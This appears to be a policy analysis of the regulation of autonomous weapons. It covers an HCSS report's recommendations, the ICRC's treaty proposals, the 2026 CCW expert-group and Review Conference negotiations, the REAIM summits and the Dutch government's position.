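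In a hypothetical case, a Dutch army commander deploys drones in an area with little civilian traffic, limits their flight time and assigns trained operators. One drone mistakes a farmer's tractor for an armoured vehicle, and the governor approves the attack because it receives the same faulty label. The operator's display shows that the software is 97% certain, the operator has only a few seconds to react, and the farmer dies. Prosecutors find no criminal intent. Under a war-torts regime with strict liability, the Netherlands would have to compensate the family without proof of fault if the attack counted as a serious violation. No such regime exists, so the family would depend on the ordinary rules of state responsibility, which the authors found difficult to apply when so many people and companies had a part in the weapon.

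Most of the safeguards in this example depend on a government that wants them to work, so they could make the Dutch drone considerably safer but have almost no effect on the copy.

### The workshop and the recommendations

HCSS presented the catalogue and the map to about twenty experts on 2 December 2019. They came from ministries, armed forces, NGOs, industry and research institutions, and had legal, military, political or technical backgrounds. In mixed groups, they held a moderated but open discussion, mainly about whether other solutions existed and which were most feasible given what the key actors wanted. Chavannes and colleagues published no vote or record of who said what. HCSS analysts then drew conclusions from the discussion, and the authors turned these into five insights.

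They first concluded that existing regulation suffices, but that states need to work out how it applies to AWS. They saw more to gain from complying with existing rules, above all Article 36. They also concluded that dependence on private companies calls for non-legal tools such as codes of conduct and explainable AI. They argued that national technical standards can become international ones if like-minded states promote them. China, they observed, was leading the drafting of facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and such standards may later be used in weapons. Finally, they argued that policymakers need to understand the technology better, because the gap between them and the engineers is growing.

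The ten recommendations are for officials in the ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence, which had paid for the report, and in the Ministry of Economic Affairs. Five recommendations are domestic:

- review compliance with IHL, and publish and regularly update guidelines on how it applies to AWS;
- set technical standards, and guidelines for companies' codes of conduct;
- keep retesting systems so that they suit the environment in which the army will use them;
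- improve policymakers' technical knowledge, if necessary by hiring specialists;
- have soldiers, contractors and policymakers work closely together.

The other five are international:

- clarify how existing law applies and promote compliance, especially with Article 36;
- turn good domestic standards into international ones;
- share experience with other states and the public;
- form a "coalition of the willing" that sets standards and splits the cost of verifying the technology;
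- support an international community of technical and legal experts who can advise policymakers.

The Netherlands could begin on most of this without waiting for the United States, Russia or China, which is an advantage after years of deadlock. But the recommendations almost entirely leave out two problems that the authors had identified. None mentions exports or proliferation, where the map had shown the gap. None mentions war torts or any other form of compensation either, although the authors had written that states "can be made to comply" with compensation mechanisms while trust for a wider agreement develops, without explaining who would make them comply.

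### Does existing regulation suffice?

The evidence that existing law is sufficient is weaker than HCSS's announcement suggests. Chavannes and colleagues attribute to "many participants" only the view that relevant legal frameworks exist. They do not say how many participants shared the stronger view that existing rules have sufficient depth to regulate the new technology, and they immediately add that it needs further specification. None of the published discussion questions was directly about whether existing law was enough. The finding is best read as the authors' interpretation of a conversation among people HCSS had invited.

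It is also hard to reconcile with an earlier chapter of the same report on the law's problems. The authors write there that it is unclear whether AWS can comply with the principles of IHL at all, or whether Article 36 reviews can prevent violations. They worry that interacting autonomous systems might misread a threat and start or escalate an unintended conflict, with nuclear forces as the most alarming case. They do not know whose acts count as the state's when software developers, contractors and commanders all contribute, or how courts should establish criminal intent. They add that export controls are hard to apply to weapons that are partly software. Months earlier, the ethics study had concluded that no body of law "fully suffices" to close the accountability gap.

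The two positions are consistent if "suffices" refers to the rules of conduct. IHL already forbids attacks on civilians and disproportionate attacks, whatever weapon an army uses, so states need no new principle to make a massacre by an autonomous weapon illegal. They do lack an agreed account of what the existing principles require of a machine and its users, which clarification could supply. The accountability gap lies in the rules of responsibility, which determine who goes to prison and who pays after a violation. This is probably the most charitable reading of Chavannes's work as a whole, and it explains why the governance report describes war torts as a complement to existing law.

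On that reading, though, the conclusion is narrower than the announcement. Clarifying the law will not create a court for war torts or change what prosecutors must prove about intent. Crootof (2022), in *War Torts*, describes a gap that would remain even if everyone agreed on how IHL applies. Closing it would take new law, because states owe reparations for unlawful acts, but nobody is liable when a lawful attack unintentionally harms civilians, however many it hurts. The farmer's family might fall into this gap if the army had taken every precaution the law required.

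Clarifying existing law may not be easy either. To publish guidelines on how IHL applies to AWS, a ministry has to answer questions that the authors list as open, such as how a machine should recognise a combatant. A government can answer them for its own forces, but states have to negotiate any answers that bind others, and the major powers' reluctance to give up useful weapons will be as much of an obstacle as it was to defining human control.

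Chavannes and colleagues also give a stronger argument for working with existing law than the claim that it is sufficient. Much about the technology was still unknown in 2020, which made precise definitions difficult, and states feared that new agreements would hold back innovation. Improving existing regimes therefore looked like the most feasible course. That is a good reason for a ministry to start there, but it doesn't show that the existing rules are enough, since a new treaty can be necessary even when it isn't achievable.

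## Existing law or a new treaty: the opposing cases and the evidence

When Chavannes and her colleagues advised Dutch ministries to work with existing law, a treaty seemed unattainable. By September 2026, 76 states wanted to negotiate one, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, about 55% of its 128 members. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single objection can block negotiations there.

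### The case for binding rules

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has one of the most detailed proposals, wants to outlaw autonomous weapons whose effects their operators cannot adequately predict, and those that target people directly. Its representative Gisel stressed in August 2026 that it is not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons, according to Al-Monitor (2026). States could keep other autonomous weapons under restrictions. In a position paper on humanitarian law, ICRC (2026) lists limits on the type of target, on the duration, scale and area of an operation, and on use where civilians are present. People would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

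The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the reasons for banning autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of violating IHL, which protects civilians and also soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also expects these weapons to spread to armed groups, criminals and police forces, which may use force only as a last resort.

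It would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use, which can change. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that has carried soldiers but is back in ordinary service when the weapon strikes.

This restriction responds to the doubts about distinction that Chavannes raised in her interview. It would keep machines away from ambiguous targets instead of waiting for machines that can judge them. Some hard cases would remain, since a tank whose crew wants to surrender may look like any other tank. But it is far easier to test whether software recognises a tank than whether it recognises a civilian.

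Existing law does not contain these limits. For example, IHL does not specifically forbid a weapon that picks out enemy soldiers by itself. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to add prohibitions to IHL and not merely restate it.

Supporters of a treaty also worry about each state interpreting the law for itself. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Such variation is a problem for Chavannes's recommendations, half of which called for domestic measures. If thirty ministries publish guidelines on what the principle of distinction requires of a machine, they may set thirty different standards. In a short advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) adds that common rules would give developers clarity and spare them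 costly redesigns.

With the GGE's mandate about to expire, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued that the Review Conference that November was the moment to turn common understandings into action. None of these arguments depends on PAX's older objection that a machine should never decide over life and death, so a government can reject that objection and still want a treaty.

### The case for existing law

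At the September meeting, Russia said that IHL already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions or bans. It expected autonomous weapons to offer big advantages in complying with IHL. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes.

Turkey told the GGE's final session that the group's work should not even be a step towards a binding instrument, according to another United Nations transcript. India asked states not to stigmatise new technology or impede legitimate research, and pointed out that countries face different threats.

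The United States proposed more work on how existing rules apply to these weapons and on measures that help states comply. The United States and India also wanted governments to share their practices voluntarily. This is close to what Chavannes and her colleagues recommended in 2020, though the government they wrote for has since accepted the need for some prohibitions.

The best argument against a new treaty builds on the flexibility that Chavannes valued in the existing rules. A treaty about one technology depends on a definition that new technology may make outdated. It also binds only the states that join it, so if the leading military powers stayed out, most of the obligations would fall on the countries least likely to build advanced autonomous weapons. Russia's version of the argument, however, commits a state to very little, because the state accepts human control but decides for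 itself what counts as control.

HCSS published work on both sides of this dispute. *Managing RAS*, a companion paper in the institute's robotics series, called for new instruments, while the governance report and the 2021 synthesis did not. The synthesis preferred voluntary measures.

### Weapon reviews and recent wars

Chavannes and her colleagues expected much from better Article 36 reviews. Nobody has a reliable count of the states that carry them out, because Additional Protocol I does not require governments to publish the results. Some important military powers, including India, Israel, Turkey and the United States, have not joined the Protocol, although the United States reviews new weapons as a matter of national policy.

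In September 2026, Turkey, a major exporter of armed drones, accepted the GGE report's paragraph on legal reviews on the understanding that each state conducts them according to its own obligations. It added that accepting the paragraph did not mean recognising the report's wording as customary law, which would bind states whether or not they had joined the Protocol.

States that review weapons have not agreed on what to do when the software changes. The 2019 study raised the problem of updates. Seven years later, France listed legal reviews of modified systems among the subjects missing from the GGE's report. The United States said the group needed more time to settle when and how states should review modifications, and to clarify further how IHL applies to the use of these weapons. The group had already met formally for 30 days over three years. States trying to clarify existing law together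 have thus run into some of the same disagreements as they have over a treaty.

There is little evidence from recent wars. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armed drones that can strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but have not been widely deployed. Human Rights Watch also refers to growing reports of battlefield use. These accounts do not contradict Chavannes's 2020 forecast, which covered only weapons that function well.

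They also provide little evidence about whether the law is sufficient. A better test would be a documented attempt to hold someone responsible after such a weapon unlawfully killed civilians, but neither account describes one. For now, the stronger evidence against relying on existing law is that the duty to review weapons is uneven and there is no agreement on how to review software that changes.

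### Can a rule describe human control?

The GGE's September 2026 report is the furthest that CCW states have come in agreeing on wording about human control. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", and the record of the final session gives good reason to ask that.

The group did agree on a working description of the weapons. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record that delegations should judge a system by what it can do, regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. The description covers a weapon that selects which objects to attack within a category. A "specific group of targets" chosen by the people planning the attack, such as a particular formation, is treated differently. On that reading, a drone that searches an area for any armoured vehicle would count, while one sent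 after a column that planners had identified might not. A capability test would probably also cover supervised systems such as Aegis. Turkey responded that the description did not prejudge future understandings.

States found it harder to agree on control. CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the December draft that in den Bosch prepared as chair, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The July 2026 draft also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC urged states to keep those four requirements, but the final text drops them all, along with references to design and development and to ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch reports that certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions.

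In den Bosch nonetheless told the preparatory meeting that the report includes measures for various stages of a weapon's life cycle and a requirement that the weapon's use and expected effects can be understood. That preserves part of the understanding Chavannes wanted operators to have, but states removed the word "predictable", and she accepted such weapons only if they were predictable.

The surviving language on control can be interpreted broadly. Turkey understood that it did not create a legal standard beyond existing IHL or require constant, direct control at every phase of use. Italy said people could exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly. An army following Australia's "system of control" could probably accept both readings, but the campaigners who want an operator to watch the target area at the time of the attack could not.

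The control required over a weapon can reasonably vary with the situation. A ship's crew defending itself against missiles over open sea has seconds to act and few civilians nearby, while a drone might search a town for hours. A single rule strict enough for the drone might make the ship's defences useless, and a looser one would do little to protect the town. The term "context-appropriate" allowed for such differences, but Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reported that delegations were still debating its meaning in September 2025.

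A standard can vary with circumstances and still be definite if the text specifies which circumstances matter. The ICRC's restrictions depend on the target, the length and area of the operation, and the presence of civilians. The "if–then" rules in the governance report would work similarly. For example, a treaty could permit an automatic defence against missiles at sea but require human approval for each attack in a town.

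Drafting such rules therefore looks possible. Earlier versions of the chair's text included one that restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, but it was gone by July 2026. Chavannes and her colleagues had attributed the deadlock to the vagueness of "human control" and to unwillingness to accept limits. The record of 2026 suggests that this unwillingness was at least as important as the vagueness.

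### From "measures" to an "instrument"

The talks have moved slowly since the governance report appeared. The group that met in 2020 and 2021 could not agree on a report (Digital Watch, *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, 2021). In December 2021 states gave it a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Two years later they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding (United Nations, 2025).

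The Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, was supposed to decide what to do with those elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the drafts through the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, so the account of who objected to what is partly second-hand.

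A clear majority at first backed a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold, but American and Russian objections weakened the proposal over several days. At about two o'clock on the last morning, states were considering whether to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the proposal no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

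States will now spend two more years developing an instrument whose legal status they have not settled. ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The new mandate goes further than those of 2021 and 2023 because states have agreed to work on the instrument itself, but any one of them can still prevent it from becoming binding.

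Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the Convention, as Løvold recommends. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and in December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. But the states that voted for the resolution did not commit themselves to joining a treaty, and some supporters of negotiations want to keep them in Geneva. South Africa called for a clear negotiating mandate in September 2026 but cautioned against moving the discussions outside the Convention. A separate process could produce stricter rules, but the powers whose weapons most worry the campaigners would probably not take part.

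### REAIM as a coalition of the willing

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are the closest thing to a trial of the "coalition of the willing" that Chavannes and her co-authors proposed. Unlike that proposal, the summits cover military AI in general and have no system for verifying compliance.

The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit in The Hague in February 2023. The organisers did not invite Russia. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short "Call to Action". In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. The United States and China did not endorse it.

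The Netherlands and its partners brought many governments together and agreed on increasingly detailed texts with them, but did not keep the support of the major powers. The added detail may have deterred some governments, but relations between the major powers had also changed, as had American policy, and three summits are too few to separate these causes. Because none of the three texts is binding, endorsing one required little of a government, and even the wide support of 2023 is weak evidence that armies changed what they buy or how they fight.

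The Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain at the first summit, and HCSS provides its secretariat. The commission published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. Such phrases are common in technology policy, so the title's resemblance to "ethics by design" in the 2019 study does not establish a link. There is no evidence that Chavannes took part in the summits or the commission.

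### The Dutch position since 2021

The Dutch government moved towards new rules after the advisory councils took their stricter line in 2021. In its 2022 response, it supported banning weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulating those with partial autonomy. This goes beyond what Chavannes and her colleagues advised, although they had not ruled out new rules.

The Netherlands had unusual influence over the wording from 2024 to 2026 because in den Bosch chaired the GGE, but he also had to find language that Russia and the United States would accept. When the group adopted its report, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen called it "an important step in the regulation" of autonomous weapons, in a post reproduced in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

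The Netherlands was not one of the seven states that proposed negotiations in November. This is weak evidence of reluctance, since a country that has just chaired the talks has reasons to avoid taking sides. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that no delegation had got the outcome it preferred. The report he brought to consensus no longer mentioned design or ethical considerations, the main concerns of the 2019 study.
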